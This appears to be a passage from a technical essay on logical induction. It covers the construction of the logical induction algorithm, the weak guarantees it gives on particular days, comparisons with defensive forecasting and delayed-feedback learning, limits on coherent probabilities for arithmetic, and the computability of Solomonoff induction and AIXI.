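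The definition of LIA leaves some choices open, such as the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries prices. Different choices give different prices on any day. The proof works for all of them, so each choice gives another program that meets the criterion.

Like Solomonoff's predictor, LIA combines an endless list of programs, with weights that shrink by powers of two. But each program in Solomonoff's mixture has to account for the whole sequence of observations, whereas a trader only has to find a fault in the combined prices. The trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" improves the market without any information about whether φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a key difference from earlier methods, because many traders that each follow one simple pattern can together produce prices that satisfy complicated relationships.

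### How general is the construction?

Little in the proof depends on arithmetic or on polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA as receiving sentences from the deductive process as if they were bare labels. For example, it might be told that number 8517 is false, or that at least one of 92305 and 19666 is true. LIA learns about arithmetic if the labels come from a program that proves theorems of arithmetic, and about sets if the program proves theorems of set theory. If the labels stood for bits in a webcam image, LIA would learn to predict the image. One market could include labels for both mathematical sentences and image bits, and so handle logical and empirical uncertainty together, although Garrabrant and colleagues leave this idea for later work.

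The class of traders can also change in ways other than its time limit. For example, strategies need not be continuous functions. A strategy could give a range of acceptable orders at some prices, and Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem would still guarantee a solution. A trader could then buy one share of χ at any price below 50 cents, sell one at any price above 50 cents, and accept any order between these two at exactly 50 cents. The market would list χ at 50 cents, and the trader would accept an order for zero shares.

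Abram Demski uses Kakutani's theorem in this way in *Market Logic I*, an essay on how much of LIA's behaviour comes from the logic built into it. LIA values shares in worlds that obey classical logic, where exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true. Demski argues that the market's approach to the ordinary laws of probability is not evidence for those laws, because the rules for valuing shares already assume the logic behind them. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "φ or not φ" always holds. Its prices for φ and "not φ" need not add up to $1, but conditioning on "φ or not φ" restores ordinary probabilities. Demski also outlines a market that starts without any particular logic, but does not give a computable algorithm for it.

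In a talk presenting the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Andrew Critch said that an algorithm can satisfy "a fairly arbitrary set of inexploitability conditions" by using Brouwer's theorem. But the construction needs a program that can list the permitted traders and produce each one's strategy in finite time. No such program exists for the class of all computable traders, because no program can list exactly those programs that always finish. Without a fixed family of time limits, TradingFirm might never finish computing a strategy.

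Critch's remark also implies that a program can meet some conditions of this kind without reasoning well. If the permitted traders never traded, every market would meet the condition. If they all only ever bought the same sentence, a market could meet it by always pricing that sentence at $1, whether or not it was true.

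## What can be guaranteed about any particular day?

The logical induction criterion on its own guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. The way LIA's subroutines work gives it guarantees that hold every day, but they are weak for sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Forecasting methods based on the same idea have much stronger guarantees, mainly because the forecaster soon learns whether each forecast was right.

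### Changing finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets list the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. So LIA's prices would still meet the criterion if we replaced the lists for the first 10^100 days with lists that price "1+1=3" at $1 and every other sentence at zero.

The proof converts a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose the markets have the same prices from day N on, and a copy of the trader places the same orders in the other market. The copy's net worth can then differ from the original's only by a limited amount, which comes from the first N − 1 days. If the original has unlimited gains and limited losses, so does the copy.

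The copy needs one adjustment, because a trader's later orders can depend on early prices. A trader might look up the day-1 price of φ every day and buy that many shares. In the other market that price is different, so the trader would place different orders every day. The copy therefore uses formulas that contain the original market's early prices as fixed numbers. In the example above, both markets price only finitely many sentences above zero on any early day, so a program can store the early prices.

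No finite record of prices, good or bad, can show whether a market meets the criterion. Suppose a market's prices match LIA's for 10^100 days, and then the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can exploit it by buying one share a day from then on. To find out whether a market meets the criterion, one has to reason about the program that produces the prices.

### Safety and liveness

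The same issue arises in program verification, where engineers try to prove that software behaves as intended. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

A *safety property* forbids something bad, such as two processes entering a protected section of code at the same time. If a run violates it, the violation happens at an identifiable step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, and every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The program eventually stops" is a liveness property, because a program that is still running may still stop.

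If we treat each day's price list as a state, the logical induction criterion is a liveness property, because whatever prices a market has listed so far, it will be a logical inductor if it uses LIA's prices from tomorrow on.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The requirement that the price of "1+1=2" approaches $1 allows any price on any given day. If the price must instead stay above 99 cents from day 1,000 on, a price of 98 cents on day 1,001 violates the requirement.

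Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of the logical induction criterion permits every possible sequence of price lists, so no theorem about all logical inductors can rule out any prices on a fixed, finite set of days, and such theorems can only describe what happens eventually.

### Why no program can calculate a deadline for every theorem

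In every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of each theorem approaches $1. So for any margin, there is some day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can correctly calculate such a day in advance for every theorem.

Suppose there were such a program. We could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

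1. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
2. For each margin ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, calculate the deadline that would apply if φ were a theorem. Then compute prices for later days, looking for one that is not within the margin.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and the second finds nothing. If φ is not a theorem, the first search finds nothing. The price of φ can't approach $1 in this case, because a trader could then exploit the market by selling more and more shares as the price rose, just as a trader can exploit a price that falls towards zero for a sentence that is never refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that in a logical inductor the price of every sentence converges to some value. For φ that value must be below $1, so for a small enough margin the second search finds a late day on which the price is too low.

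One of the searches always ends, so together they decide whether φ is a theorem. A program that did this would separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

With such deadlines, a single day's price could show that a sentence has no proof of any length. For example, if the deadline for φ with a margin of one cent is day 1,000,000, and the price on day 1,000,001 is 98 cents, then φ has no proof.

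The result rules out only a program that handles every sentence. A program can still decide whether some kinds of sentence are theorems. For example, it can check a claim about a digit of π by computing the digit. The proof does not settle how quickly prices converge for such sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how quickly those prices converge, but they leave it to later work.

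### A limit on every trader's gains against LIA

Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rely on invariants, which are facts that remain true after every step. The proof that LIA meets the criterion contains several invariants, and we can use them to derive guarantees for particular days. Two invariants from the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues are enough. TradingFirm's net worth is always below $1, and it is always at least 2^(−k−b) times the net worth of trader k's copy with budget b, minus $2. If V is the copy's net worth on some day, in any world that is plausible on that day, then

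2^(−k−b) × V − 2 < 1, and therefore V < 3 × 2^(k+b).

TradingFirm leaves out trader k's orders before day k. If the trader's possible losses from day k on always stay below b dollars, Budgeter never changes the trader's orders, so the limit applies to the trader itself.

For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. Suppose this trader buys theorems one share at a time, always at least 10 cents too cheaply, and waits for each proof before buying again. LIA can underprice theorems this way about 63 million times.

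A trader that reinvests its winnings reaches the limit much sooner. Suppose it starts with $1 and always buys as many shares as it has dollars. If the price is 90 cents or less, its money grows by at least 10% each time the deductive process publishes the theorem it has bought. After 165 such purchases, its profit would exceed $6.3 million. If this is the 20th trader, LIA can therefore make the mistake at most 164 times.

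But a useful trader probably comes later than 20th on the list. If TradingFirm lists programs from shortest to longest, a program of only 20 bits can have a million others ahead of it. The limit on its gains is then a number with about 300,000 digits.

The proof works for any positive weights on the traders that add up to 1, so different weights would give a better limit. With a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for trader k, the limit becomes 3 × 2^b × k(k+1) dollars. For the millionth trader with a $1 budget, this is about $6 trillion, and a trader that reinvests its winnings would reach it after 309 purchases.

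### What the limit implies about prices

Once the deductive process has published a theorem, LIA's price for it must soon be close to $1. Consider a trader that runs the deductive process's program for n steps on day n and orders 2ⁿ shares of every sentence the program has published by then. These sentences are true in every plausible world, so the trader can't lose money, and a budget of $1 is enough. If it is trader k, its gain on any one of these sentences is less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. This gain is 2ⁿ times the difference between $1 and the price, so

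price > 1 − 6 × 2^(k−n).

If k is 20, on day 30 every theorem the trader has found costs more than 99.4 cents. The largest possible error halves each day after that.

For claims about digits of π, a program can work out when this trader will find the proof, so LIA has a computable deadline for these claims. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because no program can predict for every sentence whether a proof will ever appear. But the guarantee has little practical value, since anyone could look up a published theorem instead of checking its price.

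For sentences that remain undecided, the limit only rules out extreme prices. Suppose the 20th trader has a $1 budget and will spend up to 50 cents on φ if the price falls to one thirteen-millionth of a dollar. It increases its order gradually as the price approaches that level, so its strategy is continuous. At that price it would hold 6.5 million shares, and in a plausible world where φ is true, its gain would exceed the $6.3 million limit. From day 20 on, LIA's price for φ must therefore stay above one thirteen-millionth of a dollar as long as φ is true in some plausible world. By the same argument, with selling in place of buying, the price can't come that close to $1 while φ is false in some plausible world.

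This guarantee covers specific days, but it allows almost any price. If φ is the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, the guarantee permits prices of 1 cent and 99 cents as well as the sensible 10 cents.

### Why a limit on mistakes does not give a date

The limit of 164 mistakes does not determine when the last mistake will happen, because the trader has to wait for a proof after each purchase, and the proof may take a very long time.

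In the earlier example, the deductive process publishes each theorem φₙ only on day 2ⁿ, so a trader that holds one share at a time cannot make its sixth purchase until day 2^65,536. No one can run the program for that long, so it makes no practical difference whether the limit is 164 purchases or 63 million.

If proofs arrived promptly, the same limit would give a useful rate. Suppose a trader can generate one theorem a day and the deductive process publishes each one within 100 days. The reinvesting trader buys the day's theorem whenever LIA prices it at 90 cents or less, unless the trader is still waiting for the proof of a theorem it bought earlier. Each purchase accounts for at most 100 days of underpricing. If this is the 20th trader, then once it starts, LIA can underprice the day's theorem on at most 16,400 days, which is less than 1% of the first two million days.

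### Forecasting methods with explicit rates

In *Defensive forecasting*, the forecaster starts each round by seeing some background information, such as a weather map. It then states a probability that an event will happen, and learns at the end of the round whether it did. The method makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so an opponent could choose each one after seeing the forecast.

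Perdomo and Recht derive explicit rates for this setting by choosing each forecast to correct past errors. In their simplest example, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When the total is positive, the next forecast is 1, so the total can't rise. Otherwise the next forecast is 0, so the total can't fall. In effect, the forecaster predicts that each round will repeat the last one. After T rounds, the average forecast differs from the actual frequency of the event by at most 1/T.

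These forecasts have the right average, but they are always certain and often wrong. *Calibration* is a more demanding standard. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%, and similarly for every other percentage.

No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee calibration in this strict sense. An opponent who can predict the forecast can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, as with the self-referential sentence χ. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), research on defensive forecasting began in response to Mark Schervish's 1985 result that no algorithm can guarantee calibration.

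Continuity again solves the problem. *Smooth calibration* uses tests that give each round a weight between 0 and 1, depending on the forecast. A change in the forecast can change the weight by at most the same amount. A test might give the most weight to forecasts near 30% and gradually less to forecasts further away. The forecaster passes if the weighted errors nearly cancel on every such test.

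The rate comes from a short calculation. Suppose there are several tests. We can collect each round's weighted errors in a vector, with one entry per test, and add these vectors up over the rounds. If S is the sum so far and e is the new vector, then

|S + e|² = |S|² + 2 S·e + |e|².

The forecaster chooses a forecast for which S·e is zero or negative, whatever the outcome. Such a forecast always exists because the tests are continuous, and a binary search can find it quickly, whereas MarketMaker tries price lists one after another. If |e| never exceeds M, then |S|² grows by at most M² per round. After T rounds, the length of S is at most M√T, so the average error is at most M/√T.

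Perdomo and Recht extend this argument to the infinitely many tests that smooth calibration requires. They also compare a forecaster's squared error with that of the best of N other forecasters. The table shows how many rounds it takes for each of their guarantees to ensure an average error of 0.01 or less.

| Guarantee | Largest average error after T rounds | Rounds needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
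| Average forecast matches overall frequency | 1/T | 100 |
| Smooth calibration | √(2/T) | 20,000 |
| Squared error in excess of the best of a million forecasters | ln(1,000,000)/(2T) | 691 |

Tests can also depend on the background information. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as winter days and days on the coast. *Outcome indistinguishability* requires that no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from coin flips with the forecast probabilities. Perdomo and Recht prove a rate of 1/√T for outcome indistinguishability. Their tests can combine the background information with the forecast, as multicalibration requires.

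Like the logical induction criterion, these standards are met when no permitted test has lasting success against the forecaster. They also have a similar weakness, since a forecaster can meet them and still be of little use. For example, if an event happens in half of all rounds, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated even when the background information could be used to predict every outcome.

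The comparison with N other forecasters is the closest to LIA's guarantee. The forecaster's total squared error never exceeds that of the best competitor by more than ln(N)/2, which is about 6.9 for a million competitors. Like the limit on a trader's gains, this limit does not grow with time. Every round produces an outcome, so the limit on the average excess error per round falls steadily. But with LIA, a day can pass without settling any of a trader's purchases.

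Prompt feedback also makes the calculation above possible, because the forecaster needs to know its past errors to choose a forecast that offsets them. LIA does not yet know its errors on undecided sentences, so Budgeter has to consider every plausible world. The forecasting methods also have the advantage of tests that are fixed from the start and limited in size, whereas LIA has to handle a new trader every day and orders of any size.

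### When feedback can take arbitrarily long

A moderate delay only weakens the rates. Multi-agent methods, in which several learners share feedback, must routinely handle delays, and *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) also describes how a single learner can adjust to delays of any length. The learner uses the feedback received so far, plus a fixed allowance for each item still missing, to calculate how cautiously to change its predictions. The total allowance is small if few items are missing. But when the deductive process publishes φₙ on day 2ⁿ, 94 of the first 100 results are still missing on day 100.

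Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show that long delays can make the usual kind of guarantee impossible. They study forecasters that learn from small computations and predict the results of much larger ones. They replace the computations with random coins so that the best forecast is clear.

In one example, forecasters predict the first fair coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on. They make all their predictions about a coin before they learn how it landed. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of ¼ each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a squared error of 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

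After seven coins there have been 1,111,111 predictions, and a million of them concern the seventh coin. The forecaster who always says 50% has a total error of about 277,778. If the seventh coin lands heads, the gambler's total error is at most 111,111, even if every earlier coin landed tails. The gambler then appears far better because one lucky guess counted a million times, but it will appear far worse if the next coin lands tails.

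No forecaster can reliably keep up with both this gambler and another who always predicts tails. To do so, it would have to favour the correct side of every coin, but the coins are fair, so it will fail infinitely often. Each time it fails, its total error exceeds that of one of the gamblers by at least 15% of the number of predictions made so far. The average excess error therefore can't settle to zero, unlike in the last row of the table.

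Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor solve this problem by counting only some predictions. When their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters, it picks a prediction they disagree on and waits for the result before picking another, so each coin counts at most once. The trader that holds one share at a time works the same way.

EvOp's predictions eventually match those of any forecaster that makes the best possible predictions, as long as every result eventually arrives, but this can take an extremely long time. When there are finitely many forecasters, the proven limit on this time comes from repeatedly applying a function that combines the delay before each result with the wait for the next disagreement. If the result of a prediction made on day n arrives on day 2ⁿ, five repetitions of the delay alone lead from day 1 to day 2^65,536. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that to call their bounds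 weak "is an understatement".

If the task is to predict what a universal computer will output on different inputs, some of the runs never stop, so their results never arrive. The delay is then infinite, and the bound does not specify a day.

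## What had to be given up so that a program could meet the ideal?

A logical inductor lacks two properties that earlier theorists wanted ideal probabilities to have. Its prices are incoherent on every day, although they approach coherent values in the limit. Even in the limit, it need not become certain of a true general claim by checking more and more instances. Both losses are unavoidable for any program, because no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic, or approach coherent probabilities that become certain of true general claims through their instances.

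### From coherent probabilities to a complete theory

No program can compute coherent probabilities, because it could then separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a more informative proof. It shows how to use coherent probabilities to compute a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and is *complete*, meaning that it settles every sentence in its language. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can compute such a theory.

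Suppose a program returns the coherent probability of any sentence to any precision. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, … and build a theory as follows:

1. The probabilities of φ₁ and "not φ₁" add up to 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Calculate both more and more precisely until one is clearly above zero, and add that sentence to the theory.
2. Suppose the theory now contains φ₁. The probabilities of "φ₁ and φ₂" and "φ₁ and not φ₂" add up to the probability of φ₁, so again at least one is above zero. Find it in the same way, and add φ₂ or "not φ₂" accordingly.
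3. Continue through the list, always keeping the probability of everything added so far above zero.

The two calculations in each step have to run side by side, since no finite precision can show that a probability is exactly zero.

Coherence gives every refutable sentence probability zero, so Peano arithmetic can't refute any finite part of this theory. The theory contains every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has probability zero, and for every other sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. A program has therefore computed a complete and consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

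Mercier and colleagues also show that any coherent assignment amounts to distributing probability over complete, consistent theories. If an undecidable sentence has probability 30%, the theories that contain it have 30% of the total probability. No program can compute any one of these theories.

It does not help to settle for lower bounds. If a program has established that "not φ" has a probability of at least 0.3, then φ has a probability of at most 0.7. A program that could approach every coherent probability from below could therefore also approach it from above, and it would know when it was close. (Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument because its probabilities for the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1.)

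### Incoherent every day, coherent in the limit

Logical induction avoids the impossibility because its criterion does not require prices to be coherent on any given day. LIA's daily prices are very incoherent. Each day, MarketMaker prices finitely many sentences and sets the rest to zero, so infinitely many theorems have price zero, and infinitely many sentences have price zero along with their negations. The prices are coherent only in the limit, and the limiting prices are limit-computable but not computable.

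It is relatively easy to write a program whose probabilities approach coherence. Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences and add each one to a theory unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. A program can't tell whether a refutation will ever turn up, but it can assume there is none, keep searching, and revise its later choices if it finds one. Each choice changes only finitely many times. The result gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, even the undecidable ones. To get probabilities in between, they build several theories from different starting assumptions and average them.

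Abram Demski proposed a random version in 2012, which draws sentences one at a time and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence φ is the chance that it ends up among those kept. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that draws random programs instead of sentences.

These constructions leave open how a program should behave on the way to the limit. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Demski required the nth approximation to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. A program can meet this requirement by waiting for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can start with every sentence at probability 0 and raise each theorem to 1 when its proof appears, ending up certain of all the theorems and nothing else. In their view, the real difficulty is recognising patterns well before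 the proofs arrive. The logical induction criterion addresses this by testing the prices of sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice because nobody can tell how far a guess is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. A close guess is therefore no more useful than a distant one. They accept that many statistical methods also have guarantees only in the limit, but statisticians usually know how fast those methods converge.

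This objection applies fully to the limit of a logical inductor's prices, but differently to the daily prices, which a program calculates exactly. Someone who uses LIA can act on today's price without estimating the limit. For undecided sentences, however, the guarantees about today's price are so weak that the user has little reason to rely on it.

### Growing certain of a general claim

"This program never stops" is a general claim, since it means that for every number n, the program is still running after n steps. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a condition on the probabilities of such claims. The probability that every number has property F should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. A reasoner that has checked all the instances would then be certain of the general claim.

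The condition sounds modest, but Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent reasoner who satisfies it must know every truth of arithmetic. The argument builds up from simple sentences to complicated ones:

- Peano arithmetic settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, so these claims have probability 1 if true and 0 if false.
- Suppose a finite calculation can check whether any given number has property F. If every number has it, then each instance has probability 1, and so does any finite batch of instances. Gaifman's condition then gives the general claim probability 1. If some number lacks F, Peano arithmetic refutes the general claim, so its probability is 0.
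- "Some number has property F" is the negation of a general claim, so its probability is also correct.
- "This program stops on every input" says that for every input there is some number of steps after which the program has stopped. Each instance is a "some number" claim, whose probability is already correct, so the same reasoning gives the whole sentence the correct probability.

Every sentence of arithmetic has only finitely many layers of "every" and "some", so repeating the argument covers them all and leaves the reasoner with no uncertainty. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true. But a formula can define any limit-computable function, so no program can compute these probabilities, even in the limit.

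Garrabrant and colleagues state that even a weaker form of the condition, covering only general claims whose instances a program can check, is incompatible with computable approximation and coherence in the limit. We can see why by repeating the earlier construction with a machine that can answer every question about whether a program stops. Such a machine could compute any limit-computable probability exactly. If those probabilities were coherent and gave probability 1 to every true claim that a program never stops, the machine could use them to compute a complete, consistent theory containing all of those claims. But a version of Gödel's theorem for such machines shows that none of them can compute such a theory.

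Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a stronger result, which assumes some weaker properties in place of full coherence, at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner that becomes certain of every true general claim whose individual cases can be checked by computation must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true sentences with one more layer of quantifiers, such as "this program stops on every input". Even after unlimited thought, the reasoner would be almost sure that a particular program never stops on some input, although it stops on all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no program can approach beliefs that are even weakly coherent, satisfy Gaifman's condition, and avoid extreme probabilities for sentences without a proof or refutation.

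Sawin and Demski's theorem applies to a well-known proposal by Hutter and colleagues. Their *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) developed probabilities for higher-order logic, in which sentences can make claims about all properties as well as all objects. They wanted the probabilities to satisfy Gaifman's condition and not be dogmatic. By the theorem, no program's guesses converge on these probabilities, whereas a program can at least approach Solomonoff's predictor from below.

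An example of a general claim is that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will never stop. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the claim is true, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns not to expect the program to stop by any computable deadline. For example, its price on day n for "the search stops within 2ⁿ steps" approaches zero. But its price for "the search eventually stops" approaches some value above zero.

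The criterion requires this remaining doubt. If the price of "the search eventually stops" fell to zero, a trader that kept buying shares as the price fell would exploit the market. The shares would never pay out, because the search never stops, but the criterion counts their value in every plausible world, and in some of those worlds the search stops. A market that satisfied Gaifman's condition here would therefore violate the logical induction criterion. This rule for valuing shares rules out Gaifman's condition here, but it also helps make the criterion satisfiable, because it lets Budgeter check a trader's losses with a truth table.

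### Putnam's programme for a learning machine

Mercier and colleagues reached their results while studying a much older project. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of probabilities for a language that could express scientific hypotheses. Science needs mathematics, so the language should include at least arithmetic. Putnam also wanted the probabilities to be accessible, and he described such a system as a design for a "learning machine".

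In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed a framework that adds empirical terms to the language of arithmetic, for sentences such as "the 50th observed swan is white". Their possible worlds differ only in the empirical facts, and in all of them the objects are the ordinary whole numbers and the arithmetical symbols have their usual meaning. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities, so no program can compute them.

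Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed to call a system of probabilities definable if a formula can define its values for simple empirical sentences, which do not use "every" or "some". These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, because the definable part no longer covers the sentences that made the language rich.

Deleting Gaifman's condition from the framework's axioms would not help, because the condition follows if every world contains only the objects 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such worlds, "some number has F" is true exactly when at least one of these objects has F. The probability of that claim must then be the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F" and so on, which is what Gaifman's condition requires. Keeping the condition but allowing worlds with additional objects would not help either,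 because the condition would still force the probabilities to match arithmetical truth.

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop both assumptions and rely on proof instead of truth. In their weaker framework, theorems have probability 1, and the probability that at least one of two sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities if Peano arithmetic proves that they can't both be true. Garrabrant and colleagues require this coherence in the limit. A program can approach such probabilities but can't compute them, as the construction of a complete theory shows.

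The paper does not discuss logical induction, but it ends by looking for something similar, a computable probability function that learns logically. It leaves open how to define one. One of its suggestions is to use "impossible worlds", which need not be consistent, and to require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B.

LIA's plausible worlds are close to this suggestion, since they may contradict theorems that the deductive process has not published yet. Once the process publishes A and "A implies B", every plausible world makes B true, so LIA's price for B approaches $1 even if the process has not published B. Logical induction supplies a computable reasoner of roughly the kind suggested for arithmetic, but its probabilities are not coherent at any finite stage.

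### Is computability the real difference from Solomonoff?

Mark Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, an introduction for readers with little mathematical training, contrasts Solomonoff's uncomputable algorithm with the computable algorithm for logical induction. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the contrast misleading, because Solomonoff induction also has computable versions, which limit the complexity of the programs they consider, and logical induction also has uncomputable versions, which remove the limit on the traders.

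We could take a million programs that predict the next bit, give each a time limit and a default prediction to use if it runs out of time, and average them with equal initial weights. This average is computable, and it provably meets a standard of its own, which is to give any sequence at least a millionth of the probability that the best of the million programs gives it.

Any computable market can be exploited by a computable trader that runs the market's program and bets against its prices. But a machine that could answer halting questions could run LIA's construction with all computable traders. Each day it would check whether each program on the list will finish, and record no order for those that won't. The resulting prices would be limit-computable.

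Another commenter wondered whether removing the time limit would make logical induction trivial, since a trader with a halting oracle could immediately identify every theorem and correct its price. Someone pointed out in reply that removing the limit does not admit uncomputable traders. They added that even a trader who knew everything would not correct all the prices in one step, because the criterion tolerates finite losses.

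The objection shows that changing the class of programs either method considers changes how much computation it needs. But the methods still differ on arithmetic. A coherent mixture needs complete theories, and no program can compute even one complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, so limiting the programs leaves the mixture empty. A time-limited predictor could still forecast which results the deductive process will publish, treating them as a stream of bits, but that would not give it coherent probabilities for all sentences. A trader does not need a complete theory. It can, for instance, compare only the prices of a sentence and its double negation.

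The two ideals also apply to different things. Solomonoff's ideal is the limit itself, and a program's successive guesses matter only as a way to approach it. The logical induction criterion applies to the whole sequence of daily prices, and the limit of those prices does not meet it. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that any fixed list of prices, repeated every day, is exploitable, even if the list is coherent and is not required to be computable.

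A trader can exploit a coherent list of prices as follows. It starts with ten sentences for which Peano arithmetic rules out no combination of truth values. There are 1,024 combinations, and their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader goes through the combinations one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for exactly what they cost, then spends up to $1 on the next combination, buying at most 1,024 shares. When it reaches the cheap combination, it holds 1,024 shares and is ahead by at least $1,023 in the plausible worlds where that combination is true. It then does the same with eleven sentences, then twelve, and so on. It never has more than $1 at risk, and its possible gains have no limit.

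This trader can't exploit a logical inductor, whose prices must keep moving enough to make it lose money on its resales. But it is debatable whether the criterion should count the trader's success against the fixed prices. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests that it may be unreasonable to require protection in worlds that are impossible to name. In the world where such a trader succeeds, its net worth is −$1 most of the time and only occasionally reaches a high peak. A weaker criterion could count this as exploitation only if the trader's wealth approached infinity, which it doesn't.

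## What would running code gain by provably meeting the criterion?

A program that provably meets the logical induction criterion has every property that anyone proves for logical inductors in general. Theorems about Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI do not carry over in this way to the programs that approximate them. The gain is limited, because the inherited properties describe an endless run and a real machine stops after finitely many days. Meeting the criterion also takes a great deal of computation, because any program that does so must eventually exceed every polynomial time limit.

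### Which theorems carry over?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems for every market that meets the criterion, whatever program produces the prices. A programmer who replaces LIA with something better has only one thing to prove, which is that the new program also meets the criterion. The theorems then cover cases such as these:

- Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day. The price on day n of the nth theorem approaches $1, even if its proof is far too long to appear by then.
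- Suppose it writes down one computer program a day instead, and each of these programs eventually stops. The price on day n of "the nth program stops" approaches $1, however long the programs run.
- If no fast method predicts remote digits of π better than chance, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Meeting the criterion exactly also helps when one calculation builds on another. To add a consistent assumption ψ to a logical inductor, a program can divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ and cap the result at 1. Without the cap, early prices of 12 cents for "φ and ψ" and 1 cent for ψ would give a probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so the programmer needs no further proof. With an approximation, division can magnify the errors. If the ideal probabilities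 are 0.001 and 0.002, their ratio is one half, but a program whose values are within 0.001 of the ideal could return any ratio from 0 to 1.

All of these guarantees concern behavior in the limit, so they don't rule out any prices in a machine's first thousand days. The proof applies to the source code running forever on a computer with unlimited memory. Under those conditions, no fast trader could profit forever from the same kind of mistake at limited risk. The weak bounds that hold on particular days come from LIA's own subroutines, so a replacement program would not inherit them.

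### How far from computable are Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI?

The last section's average of a million time-limited programs is a natural computable substitute for Solomonoff's predictor, but it lacks the predictor's main guarantee. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that guarantee as convergence to the correct beliefs whenever a computable random process generates the data. If the true process is not among the million, the average may never converge on it. The average does have a guarantee of its own, which is proved separately.

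The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks problems by how far they are from computable. Level Δ⁰₁ contains the computable problems. Level Δ⁰₂ contains the limit-computable ones, which a machine could solve outright if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given ordinary program stops. Level Δ⁰₃ contains the problems it could solve with a stronger oracle, which does the same for programs that use the first oracle, and so on.

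Solomonoff's M is not quite a probability measure, because it leaves some chance that the sequence ends. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, the usual correction gives a limit-computable predictor. AIXI is harder to compute, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) compares two definitions of it. Hutter's original definition takes a plan's value over a fixed number of cycles, then takes the limit as that number grows. The recursive definition calculates each cycle's value from the value of the next. The table gives the level at which a machine could choose AIXI's actions.

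| Definition of AIXI | Best action | Action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's original | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Recursive | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

These are upper limits on the difficulty. The paper also proves lower limits. No program can compute either version, and no program's guesses can converge on the actions of Hutter's original version, even with the allowance of ε.

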